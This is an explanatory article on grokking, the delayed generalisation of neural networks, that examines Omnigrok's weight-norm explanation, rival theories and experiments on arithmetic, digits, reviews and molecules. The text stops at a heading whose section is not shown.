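# Explanations of grokking after its discovery: Omnigrok, its rivals and the claims of universality

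## What grokking is and what an explanation must account for

Grokking is a pattern of delayed learning in neural networks. A network first learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly while doing little better than chance on examples outside the training set. After thousands or even hundreds of thousands of further training steps, it becomes accurate on the unseen examples too. In most applications, success on unseen examples, which machine-learning researchers call generalisation, improves alongside performance on the training data.

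In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect and named it after a verb that Robert Heinlein coined in the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, meaning to understand something completely. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on tables of binary operations. A binary operation takes two items and returns a third. One example is addition modulo 97, which works like a clock face with 97 positions, so 50 + 60 gives 13. Its full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Power and colleagues trained each network on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest, which they compared to solving a Sudoku. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or any order, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

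Power and colleagues' best-known run trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to catch up. These figures are extreme. They had switched off weight decay, which normally shortens the delay, to show how late generalisation can begin.

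### Loss, logits and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, the initialisation, and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the right ones. The test loss, which many papers call validation loss, is the same measure on held-out examples. A network with a low training loss and a high test loss has overfitted, meaning it has memorised the training examples without learning the rule behind them.

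For a task like modular addition, the network produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The logits z are converted to probabilities by dividing e^(z_c), for each answer c, by the sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. With 113 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7, and a network that is confidently wrong has a higher loss.

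Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, which matters for several explanations of grokking. If every training answer is right, doubling all the logits changes none of the answers but still lowers the training loss, so training keeps pushing toward larger logits. This growing confidence tends to raise the loss on held-out examples that the network gets wrong. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the validation loss rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, then fell.

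The overall size of the weights also plays a large part in the debate. It is usually measured by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two settings directly influence it. The initialisation scale, α, multiplies the standard random starting weights. Weight decay, γ, shrinks all weights a little at each step. A common version multiplies them by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the weights lose 0.1% per step and would halve in about 700 steps if nothing else changed them. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the general term for techniques that discourage overfitting.

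### A run on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed one such run in unusual detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs and the values of η and γ just given. Every step used the whole training set.

The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 1,400. Training and test loss then stayed flat for the next 8,000 steps, so anyone watching only those two curves would have had little reason to continue training. At around step 9,400 the test loss dropped suddenly. Test accuracy was near 100% after roughly 10,000 steps, and the whole transition was over by step 14,000. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising was therefore more than 8,000 steps, about six times as long as memorising took. In four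 further runs from other random starting weights, memorising again took around 1,400 steps, but the network generalised at different times.

The network kept changing during the plateau. The sum of its squared weights fell smoothly throughout, then more sharply when the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues had also worked out the method that the finished network used, which treats addition as rotation around a circle, so they could check how far earlier versions of the network already relied on it. They removed that method's components from the network's output and measured the loss on the training data. This loss rose steadily during the plateau, as the network gradually moved from memorised answers to computed ones on examples it was already getting right. This is good evidence that a slower process underlies the sudden jump in accuracy. The measurement does not provide a way to predict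 the jump, because it depends on knowing the final method, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for when the change will come.

### The facts to explain

The delay is the central puzzle. Once the training loss is close to zero, the training examples provide hardly any signal for changing the weights, yet the network still moves from one solution to a very different one. A good explanation has to identify what causes this change and why it takes so long.

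An explanation must also account for the influence of weight decay. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, less weight decay meant a much longer delay, and networks without weight decay or some other regularisation did not grok at all. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared depths, architectures and activation functions under matched conditions and found that weight decay was the main factor controlling whether and when grokking occurred. But in the division run of Power and colleagues, the network generalised without weight decay. Minibatches, which train on a random part of the data at each step, may help explain the difference. Power and colleagues used them in most runs and found that the noise they add helps generalisation. An explanation should therefore give weight decay a role without making it strictly necessary.

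The amount of training data has an equally strong effect. Power and colleagues measured it on a table for combining reorderings of five objects. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over five points. The time to fit the training data hardly changed, and if anything fell. With enough data, the delay disappears and the training and test losses fall together.

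Networks trained on too little data do not generalise within the time available. The threshold is called the critical data size, and the delay before generalisation grows rapidly as the training set shrinks towards it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports such a threshold in networks of only about 12,000 parameters. Experiments alone cannot fully distinguish networks that will never generalise from those that need longer training, so the claim that networks below the threshold never generalise is firmer where a theory explains the threshold. On some tasks, even a large share of the data is not enough. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues failed to generalise within their training budget even with 95% of the table.

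Finally, most everyday training shows no grokking. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), networks grokked modular arithmetic with 33%, 31% and 30% of the data, and the delay grew at each reduction. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, training for many extra epochs (passes through the data) made a negligible difference to test accuracy. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that standard initialisation normally makes the starting weights small enough to avoid a delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that smaller networks learned modular arithmetic without any delay, even when their estimated capacity was well above what memorising the training set required. The ability to memorise is evidently not enough to cause a delay, which seems to depend on how fast a network memorises compared with how fast it generalises.

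### Explanations on offer by autumn 2022

By the time *Omnigrok* appeared in October 2022, there were three main proposals. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) attributed grokking to the slow formation of good representations. The networks they studied represent each symbol as a list of numbers, called its embedding. In their simplified model for ordinary addition, the network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose the decoder has learned from the training data that 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same list as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will also answer 14 for 5 + 9, even though it never trained on that sum. When the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, this works for all pairs of inputs with the same sum, and the network can fill in the whole addition table.

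Whenever two training examples have the same answer, training pulls the sums of their embeddings together. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues modelled this pull with a simplified loss, the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over pairs of training examples with i + j = m + n, divided by the total squared length of the embeddings E. With few examples, these constraints leave the embeddings free to settle in a disorderly arrangement. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a threshold at about 40% of the addition table, and trained networks showed the same threshold. Above it, more data strengthens the constraints and the embeddings organise faster. Generalisation is delayed when the decoder memorises faster than the embeddings organise. When the researchers varied the learning rates and weight decay, they found four regimes: prompt generalisation, grokking, memorising only, and failure even to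 memorise. Grokking lay between prompt generalisation and memorising only, and they took it as a sign of badly chosen settings. With strong dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 generalised in under 1,000 steps, without the delay.

The representation account explains the critical data size better than the other early proposals because it derives the threshold instead of just describing it. It is less useful for real networks because its simplified loss leaves out the decoder and its predictions only roughly match measured training times.

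Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, looked to the training algorithm instead. Most grokking experiments use Adam or a close relative, an adaptive optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight). Very late in training without weight decay, they saw the norm of the last layer repeatedly grow rapidly and then level off. Each switch from growth to plateau came with a spike in the training loss and a burst of change in the network's internal features, and generalisation tended to follow. The name comes from their guess that the growing weights reach a sharply curved part of the loss surface, which throws them to another region. They tested the link by raising ε, a small constant in Adam that limits how much it magnifies tiny gradients. At the largest value the slingshots vanished,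 and the network had still not generalised after 500,000 steps. This suggests that slingshots contribute to generalisation, but a larger ε also weakens late training steps, so the test does not isolate their effect. Thilak and colleagues also found that weight decay gave comparable generalisation much faster and without the instability, and they offered no theory of why slingshots happen. The mechanism may explain some runs without regularisation, but grokking does not require it.

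The third proposal came from work on a different task. In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits matter. A guess with all but one of the relevant bits correct predicts no better than a random guess, so nothing seems to guide the search. An early idea about grokking, which Nanda and colleagues credit to Beren Millidge, was that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it finds one that generalises. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found strong evidence against random search on parity. Over a million trials, none succeeded unusually early, though some should have if the search were random. The time to success depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on the order of the examples.

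Barak and colleagues traced the success to the average gradient at the start of training, which is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. Training amplifies this difference long before accuracy improves, and they proved that the difference is enough for certain networks to find the answer. Their main experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorise and no grokking in the strict sense. Grokking did appear reliably when they used a small fixed training set with weight decay. Hidden progress explains well why a long plateau can end abruptly, but it explains much less about why memorising should come first.

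*Omnigrok* added a fourth candidate, a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm, and others followed. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) list eleven mechanisms. They conclude that no single one fully explains the behaviour, and that the mechanisms are "not mutually exclusive" and may act at different stages of training. That is plausible for some combinations, such as a slow change of representation driven by weight decay. But the survey also records evidence against several of the eleven, including networks that formed orderly representations and still failed to generalise. It cites three works that found weight decay necessary and eight that did not. The explanations seem compatible partly because researchers tested them on different tasks with different settings. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), which reproduces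 the effect on addition modulo 97, proposes a further cause.

### Two meanings of "universality"

Claims that grokking is universal concern two separate questions. One is whether grokking occurs across tasks and kinds of learner. The tables in Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey include nine types of model, among them linear models and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks in the usual sense. The tasks range from arithmetic to images, film reviews and molecules. These examples show that grokking can occur in many settings, but not that it occurs there under normal training, because experimenters often shrink the data set or enlarge the starting weights to produce it.

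The other question is whether different networks trained on the same task learn the same solution. In Nanda and colleagues' five main runs, the networks all learned the same general method for modular addition, but each used its own set of rotation speeds. Whether these count as the same solution depends on how closely two solutions must match. Evidence on one question does not settle the other, because networks could all reach an identical solution without any delay, or all grok and still finish with different algorithms.

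## Omnigrok: how large weights are supposed to cause the delay

*Omnigrok* (Liu and colleagues, October 2022) attributes grokking to weights that are too large. A network with large weights can quickly fit its training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Weight decay then shrinks the weights, often very slowly, until they reach a size at which the network generalises. This account is meant to explain grokking in networks whose starting weights an experimenter has enlarged. Networks trained on arithmetic tasks grok from ordinary starting weights, and for those Liu and colleagues add an argument about how the network represents numbers.

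### Losses at a fixed weight norm

One can picture a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The weight norm is the distance of this point from the origin, where every weight is zero. All networks with the same norm lie on a sphere around the origin and differ only in direction, meaning in the signs and relative sizes of their weights.

Training loss and test loss depend on both the norm and the direction. To isolate the norm, Liu and colleagues define a reduced loss. They fix a norm w, search the sphere for the weights θ*(w) that give the lowest training loss, and read off both losses at that point:

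reduced training loss at w = L_train(θ*(w))

reduced test loss at w = L_test(θ*(w))

Repeating this for many norms gives two curves. The search doesn't use the test data, so the second curve shows how well a network generalises when it has been trained only to find the best fit at that norm. In practice, Liu and colleagues take an ordinary training step, rescale all the weights back to norm w, and repeat until the loss settles. They treat the resulting network as the best one on the sphere, but acknowledge that this is generally untrue for neural networks, because a search can settle at a minimum that is not the lowest.

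The reduced training loss is L-shaped. At small norms, the loss is high because the network cannot produce outputs that match the training answers. As the norm grows, the loss falls almost to zero and stays there. In principle it should never rise again. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. In such a network, multiplying the weights of one layer by some factor and dividing those of the next layer by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. A suitable factor can raise the norm to any larger value, so a good fit at one norm guarantees an equally good fit at all larger ones. On some tasks the measured training loss did rise at very large norms, which Liu and colleagues attributed to optimisation difficulties.

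The reduced test loss is a U-shaped function of the weight norm. It is high at small norms because a network that cannot fit the training examples cannot predict new ones either. It is also high at large norms, where many networks fit the training examples but most of them predict new ones poorly. The loss is lowest in between, at the critical norm, w_c. Statistical models show the same trade-off, since one that is too simple misses the pattern and one that is too flexible also fits the noise in its data.

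Double descent is a well-known exception to that rule. As a model gets more parameters, its test error can rise and then fall again. Liu and colleagues reply that the U shape returns with the weight norm on the horizontal axis instead of the number of parameters. The result they cite covers linear regression, which is much simpler than a neural network.

Omnigrok calls the combination of the two curves the LU mechanism. Below w_c, both losses fall as the weight norm grows. Above w_c, the training loss is flat while the test loss rises, and grokking can happen in this region.

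The name "Goldilocks zone" for the region around w_c comes from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), which instead defined the zone as a range of distances from the origin at which the loss curves upwards in almost every randomly chosen direction. In a related experiment, Fort and Scherlis trained networks whose weights could move only within small random slices of a sphere. Accuracy on held-out data was poor on spheres both smaller and larger than the one where standard initialisation places the weights. This resembles a U-shaped error curve, but it supports a critical norm in full networks only indirectly, because a network confined to a slice has far fewer ways to adjust than one in ordinary training.

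### From the two curves to a delay

Suppose a network starts with a norm w_0 well above w_c. Many solutions there fit the training data, so training soon finds a nearby one that probably generalises badly. The training loss and its gradient are now nearly zero, so without regularisation the network would stay where it is.

Weight decay adds a slight slope to the flat part of the L. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ and nothing else changes the norm, then after n steps the norm is

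w(n) = w_0 (1 − ηγ)^n ≈ w_0 e^(−ηγn).

Setting this equal to w_c gives the number of steps before the network reaches the critical norm:

n ≈ ln(w_0/w_c) / (ηγ).

Liu and colleagues write the delay as ln(w_0/w_c)/γ, which leaves out the learning rate η and so measures time in units of 1/η steps. Dividing by η gives the delay in steps. For a network that starts at twice the critical norm, the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.693. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.03, the weights lose 0.0009% per step and need about 77,000 steps to halve. With γ = 1, they need about 2,300.

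The starting norm affects the delay less than the weight decay does, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the norm. A network that starts at ten times the critical norm takes only 3.3 times as long as one that starts at twice that norm, whereas dividing the weight decay γ by ten always makes the delay ten times as long. The later theory in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) keeps the logarithm but allows the weights to shrink faster than the rate ηγ under some optimisers.

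These figures assume decoupled weight decay, in which the optimiser shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed this for the Adam optimiser and called the result AdamW. The older practice adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, so Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest. In AdamW as first proposed, the decay does not depend on the base learning rate, so γ = 0.03 would halve the weights in about 23 steps. The calculation above uses the form that is now usual, in which the decay per step is the learning rate times the weight decay, as given in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025).

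A network whose weight norm starts below w_c has to increase that norm before it can fit the training data. On that side of w_c, a lower training loss also means a lower test loss, so the network should generalise quickly with or without weight decay. However, very small starting weights make training difficult, and very strong weight decay shrinks all the weights to zero.

The role of the initial norm was new to some people who had followed the subject. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on a summary of *Omnigrok* called the norm's importance a "big update". The commenter had assumed that networks memorise first simply because memorising solutions are easier for the training algorithm to find.

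### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Both have five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and five outputs, with a tanh activation function that keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1. The teacher keeps its standard random weights throughout. The student starts from different random weights, multiplied by the initialisation scale α, and trains for 100,000 steps on 100 random inputs, using the teacher's outputs as the correct answers. Another 100 inputs serve as the test set. The student has about 11,200 adjustable numbers and only 500 target values to match, so it has ample capacity to memorise them.

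The task is to predict numbers, so there is no natural measure of accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01.

They measured the reduced losses first. The training loss fell until α reached about 1 and stayed near zero beyond that. The test loss was lowest at about α = 1 and rose on both sides. Both curves have the predicted shape, but the design of the task makes a minimum near 1 likely, because the teacher is itself a perfect solution and has the norm of a standard initialisation. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about where w_c lies on other tasks, or whether there is a single such value.

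They then trained students normally, with nothing holding the norm in place, from α = 0.5 and α = 2:

| Weight decay | Start at α = 0.5 | Start at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | generalises quickly | fits the training data, never generalises |
| γ = 0.03 | generalises quickly | groks |
| γ = 1 | generalises quickly | generalises with a shorter delay |

For α = 2, they also tried values of γ between 0.03 and 1. The time to reach 95% accuracy on the training data did not depend on γ. The time to reach 95% on the test data was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts.

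This is good evidence that weight decay drives the slow phase in this task, but weaker evidence that the norm itself causes the delay, because any process that weight decay drives at a rate proportional to γ would give the same relation. A more specific prediction is that the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting norm. Testing this requires several large initialisations, and Liu and colleagues used only one here.

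Liu and colleagues describe the optimiser only as Adam, which leaves it unclear how the weight decay was applied. If it was a penalty added to the loss, the weights should have shrunk at nearly the same speed whatever the value of γ, once the gradient of the training loss was negligible. Little would then remain except the gradient of the penalty, and γ largely cancels out when Adam divides that gradient by its own recent size. The inverse relation suggests that the decay was decoupled, or that the training gradient was not negligible.

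### Why arithmetic tasks grok from standard starting weights

Standard initialisation usually gives a norm no larger than w_c, so the theory does not yet explain why modular addition groks even when the starting weights are not enlarged.

Liu and colleagues answer that the critical norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. Their earlier theory, from Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, had already linked generalisation to the arrangement of the embeddings, but without the decoder. *Omnigrok* brings the decoder back in through its weight norm, with the claim that

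w_c(bad representation) > w_c(good representation).

Ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 shows why this might hold. If the embeddings are random, each pair of numbers gives an unrelated sum, and the decoder has to learn 55 separate cases (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one). If they are evenly spaced, there are only 19 cases, one for each possible answer. For p numbers, the number of cases grows with p² when the embeddings are random and with p when they are evenly spaced. A decoder with fewer cases to learn can use smaller weights. The network starts with random embeddings and a weight norm that suits them, which is too large for the orderly embeddings it needs to generalise.

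To study how the two interact, Liu and colleagues built a small model of addition in which each input symbol is a single number E. They measured the disorder of the representation by a quantity m, which they call messiness:

E = m E_random + (1 − m) E_linear.

The embeddings are evenly spaced at m = 0 and random at m = 1. For each combination of w and m, the researchers held both fixed and trained only the direction of the decoder's weights for 10,000 steps. This produced two maps, one of training loss and one of test loss, with the norm w on the horizontal axis and the messiness m on the vertical.

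The training loss is high and steep in a region of small norms, and flat and close to zero in a region of larger norms. A messier representation needs a larger norm to fit the training data, so the border between these regions shifts to larger norms as messiness increases. Otherwise, the training loss depends only weakly on messiness, whereas the test loss depends on it strongly. The generalising solution has low messiness and a fairly small norm.

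A network that groks starts in the steep region of this plane with messy embeddings, and the training gradient quickly carries it to the border. Momentum may take it further, into the flat region. By then it has fitted the training data, so almost no gradient is left to tidy the embeddings, and m stays where it is while weight decay reduces the norm. The logarithm of the norm falls at a constant rate of η_D γ, where η_D is the decoder's learning rate.

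Eventually the norm becomes too small for such a messy representation, and the network returns to the border. There the training loss starts to rise, and its gradient again pushes towards a larger norm and lower messiness, while weight decay pushes the norm down. The two forces cancel across the border but not along it, so the network moves slowly along the border towards tidier embeddings until it reaches the generalising solution.

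The slow part of the journey consists of the crossing of the flat region and the creep along the border. Let L be the total distance the network has to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h the drop in messiness, and θ the angle between the border and the horizontal axis. If the embeddings and the decoder have the same learning rate, the total time is

t = (L + h tan θ) / (η_D γ).

The delay is again inversely proportional to γ. The new term, h tan θ, measures how weakly the training data favour a good representation. If the border is nearly vertical, tidier embeddings barely reduce the norm that the decoder needs, and the creep takes a very long time. The term is almost six times as large at θ = 80° as at 45°.

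This account may also explain why the amount of data matters. With 55 training examples the border leans more than with 45, so the network generalises sooner. With 35 or 25 examples, the border never connects to the generalising solution, and the network never generalises, however long it trains. The account thus reproduces a critical data size, though perhaps not the right one. If the full table held the 55 pairs of the numbers 0 to 9, as these sizes suggest, the threshold lies above 64% of the table. In the earlier theory and its experiments, it was about 40% for the same numbers.

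Liu and colleagues call the path a "thought experiment". It assumes that the embeddings move in a straight line from their random starting values to even spacing, and that the decoder's weights turn so fast that their direction is always the best one for the current norm and messiness. The second assumption is doubtful in the flat region, where much of the delay arises, because the gradient that would turn the weights has almost vanished there and many directions fit the training data about equally well. The argument is a convincing account of why a weak preference for good representations could take a long time to act, but its formula is less reliable as a prediction for a real network.

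By the same reasoning, Liu and colleagues expect no long delay with images of handwritten digits under standard settings, because raw pixels are already a good enough representation for recognising most digits.

### What the theory has to assume

The explanation depends on several premises that could fail independently, and later work has challenged different ones.

The explanation assumes that there is a critical norm. Liu and colleagues concede that the U shape is "empirically common rather than provably universal". Commenters on LessWrong raised a more basic objection to using the norm. They pointed out that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can leave what it computes unchanged, so the same function can have almost any norm above some minimum. Another commenter replied that the theory does not need each function to have its own norm, only for training to find different networks at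 different norms.

The reply preserves the theory but changes what the U shape means. If a ReLU network has a solution that generalises at w_c, it has solutions that compute exactly the same function at every larger norm. The test loss rises at larger norms because training tends to find other solutions first, so the curve depends on the training algorithm and the starting point as well as the task.

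Two papers questioned *Omnigrok*'s reliance on the weight norm. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) accepts the mechanism as plausible but considers a spherical Goldilocks zone "too stringent" a requirement. In *Grokking as Compression* (2023), Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, two of whom had co-written *Omnigrok* a year earlier, proposed a measure of a network's complexity based on how many distinct linear functions it uses. They found that this measure has a simple relation to the test loss during the phase before generalisation, whereas the weight norm has a complicated one. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reported that networks grok at whatever norm they are held at, though at different speeds, which is hard to reconcile with a single critical value.

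The theory also requires the network's weight norm to be above the critical norm when memorisation ends. Doubling the starting weights achieved this in the teacher-student experiment. In modular addition, the norm rises during memorisation and later falls below its initial value, so w_0 in the formula must be the norm after memorisation. A network that groks while its norm is growing would contradict this premise even if a critical norm exists.

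Finally, the derivation treats regularisation as the only force left once the training loss is close to zero, which cannot be strictly true. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, shrinking every weight by 10% reduces every output by 27% but leaves their order unchanged, so the network gives the same answers. Weight decay alone therefore cannot turn a network that memorises into one that generalises. The training gradient has to do that, by changing the direction of the weights as it corrects for the shrinking outputs. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient also keeps pushing the logits up, which works against the decay. The model of addition avoids this because it uses the mean squared error, whose gradient does not push the outputs higher once they match their targets.

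Liu and colleagues allow the regularisation to come from sources other than weight decay. It can be implicit, meaning that the training process itself tends to favour smaller weights or simpler solutions. They need some such effect to explain networks that grok without weight decay (γ = 0), such as the one Power and colleagues trained on division. But the only regularisation in the formula for the delay is γ, so it predicts an infinite delay for those networks.

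## Omnigrok's experiments on images, reviews, molecules and arithmetic

If oversized weights cause grokking, enlarging the starting weights should delay generalization on ordinary tasks, and keeping the weights small should remove the delay on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested both predictions using handwritten digits, film reviews, molecules and modular addition, with a different kind of network for each.

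### Handwritten digits

MNIST has 60,000 training images, and small networks normally learn to classify them without a noticeable delay in generalising. Liu and colleagues changed the usual setup by training on a random 1,000 of the images and multiplying the starting weights by a constant α greater than 1. Their three-layer ReLU network was 200 neurons wide and had roughly 200,000 weights, ample for memorising 1,000 images. The loss was the mean squared difference between the network's ten outputs, one per digit, and a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine.

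The network fitted its training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had already described a version of this experiment in an appendix to their paper on representations. There they counted a network as having generalised once it passed 60% accuracy on held-out images, instead of their usual 95%. *Omnigrok* uses thresholds of 60% or 70% for MNIST and 100% for modular addition, so a network can count as generalising on the images with much lower accuracy.

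Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, repeated the experiment with starting weights eight times the standard size, as a baseline for testing a method of speeding up grokking. Without the method, the network took about 44,000 steps to generalise and finished at 89.8% accuracy. The step count is uncertain because they give the threshold for generalising as 95% accuracy, which is higher than the final score.

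Squared-error loss is an unusual choice for classification. With the more common cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues still found a delay, but a milder one.

To see why the two changes produce a delay, Liu and colleagues measured training and test error for many combinations of weight norm and number of images, holding the norm fixed each time. At the standard norm both errors are low, so generalisation is not delayed. At a larger norm with few images, the training error stays low while the test error rises, which is the mismatch their theory requires. Adding images at that norm lowers the test error again, so more data widens the range of norms at which the network generalises. With enough data, even a network with enlarged starting weights begins inside that range, and its training and test accuracy rise together.

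On a map of norm against data size, the region of low test error is shaped like a thumb. Its tip marks the critical data size, below which the network cannot generalise at any norm. The map can be used to find this size for any task with labelled examples, while the earlier theory covered only arithmetic, where the ideal representation is known. Training times fit the map, since the number of steps needed to reach 60% accuracy rises steeply as the training set shrinks towards a certain size.

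The map shows the effect of data but doesn't really explain it. A plausible reason is that each extra image rules out some of the networks that fit the data by memorising it. But when the paper came out, one of its authors wrote on LessWrong that the gap at large norms often appears only with a reduced training set, and they did not yet understand why.

The amount of data needed to remove the delay also depends on the network's depth. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST with starting weights eight times the standard size. With 5,000 images, the deeper networks took longer to generalise. With 7,000, the 4-layer network showed no significant delay, while the test accuracy of the other two rose in two jumps. At each depth, the weight norm fell along almost the same curve with either amount of data, although the networks generalised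 differently.

### Film reviews

The IMDb data set contains 50,000 film reviews, and the task is to classify each as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. They kept only the 1,000 most frequent words and held back a quarter of the reviews for testing.

With 1,000 reviews, starting weights six times the standard size and weight decay of γ = 1, the network fitted its training data within about 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000. Liu and colleagues call this a weak signal, because the improvement was more gradual than on MNIST or arithmetic. With standard starting weights and no weight decay, the network generalised early and improved little after fitting the data. The two runs differ in both starting weights and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate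 the effect of the weight norm.

The timing at least roughly matches the theory's prediction. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.001, decoupled weight decay with γ = 1 would shrink the weights from six times the standard size to 2.2 times after 1,000 steps, and to the standard size after about 1,800.

The paper's plots show training steps on a logarithmic scale. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this makes grokking look far more sudden than it is. The scale also makes short delays look long. The network took about ten times as long to start generalising as to fit its data, but the difference was only about 900 steps, compared with more than 8,000 in the modular addition run of Nanda and colleagues.

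Much longer delays are possible on the same reviews. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with starting weights ten times the standard size and γ = 0.01. Test accuracy stayed near the chance level of 50% for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. More data did not remove this delay, and even above the critical data size the network needed about 400,000 steps to generalise. On Yelp reviews, more data did remove the delay. Zhu and colleagues saw grokking there with 10% of the data but not with larger shares.

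### Molecules

Liu and colleagues trained a graph network on QM9, a database of small molecules and their properties. The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds and predicts how easily an electric field distorts the molecule's electron cloud. The evidence for grokking is a late fall in the test loss, since the network predicts a number and there is no accuracy to plot. With 200 training molecules and starting weights three times the standard size, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. With standard starting weights there was no such delay.

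Neither run used weight decay, so according to the formula for the delay, the network with enlarged weights should never have generalised. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit regularisation affected training, but they do not identify it. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to test on this task. If unidentified regularisation can replace weight decay whenever a network generalises without it, late generalisation alone is not evidence that the weights shrank.

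In *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024) removed weight decay from the 1,000-image MNIST experiment and still saw grokking with starting weights eight times the standard size. They concluded that *Omnigrok*'s explanation may not apply there. They argue that a network with large starting weights first fits rapid variations between images, many of which are artefacts of having so few examples, and learns the real pattern later. They found no delay with standard starting weights, but they also used a different optimiser for that run.

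Liu and colleagues also mapped the losses on reviews and molecules for larger data sets, and concluded that their mechanism cannot produce grokking there. The training loss rises at large norms along with the test loss, so the two no longer diverge. On MNIST, the reason was instead that extra data lowered the test error at large norms. They suspect that very large weights make the review and molecule networks hard to train. One likely cause is that the Adam optimiser takes steps of about the same size however large the weights are, so each step changes the direction of large weights less.

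Models that generalised late on these tasks also did so less well than the data allowed. When Lee and colleagues repeated the two experiments, ordinary training reached 84% accuracy on reviews, while their faster method reached 90%. On molecules, the lowest validation loss with ordinary training was almost twice that with the faster method. These differences are rough estimates because the validation sets held only 250 reviews and 50 molecules. In arithmetic, by contrast, grokking usually ends with near-perfect accuracy.

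### Removing the delay from modular addition

For the reverse experiment, Liu and colleagues used the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained on addition modulo 113. Its weight norm normally rises and then falls during training. Liu and colleagues started the network at 0.8 times the standard norm and rescaled the weights after every step to keep it there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

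This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence that the norm matters, because the researchers changed the norm itself instead of inferring its role from weight decay. On LessWrong, one of the authors suggested that the clamp might work by preventing memorising circuits from forming. But the experiment both starts with a smaller norm and prevents it from growing, so it does not show which of the two removes the delay. It also shows only that one well-chosen norm works. A separate map of the transformer's losses supports the wider theory, with the expected L and U shapes between 0.1 and 4 times the standard norm. The map put the critical data size at about 25% of the addition table, in line with earlier studies.

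Liu and colleagues then tested how the delay depends on the weight decay γ. They trained the same transformer on 30% of the table from four random starts, without holding the norm fixed. The time to reach 100% test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some starts were consistently slower than others, but all followed the same relation.

On MNIST, with starting weights nine times the standard size, the relation held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger weight decay disrupted training. With much weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than predicted, which Liu and colleagues again tentatively attributed to implicit regularisation. With γ = 0.001 and their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone would need about 2.2 million steps to bring the weights back to standard size, so even a weak additional influence could act first and would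 be easier to notice.

Fan and colleagues found the reverse order with 5,000 MNIST images. Their network grokked at γ = 0.01 but generalised without a delay at γ = 0.005. The inverse relation is well supported for modular addition but much less reliable for images.

### Why digits do not normally grok

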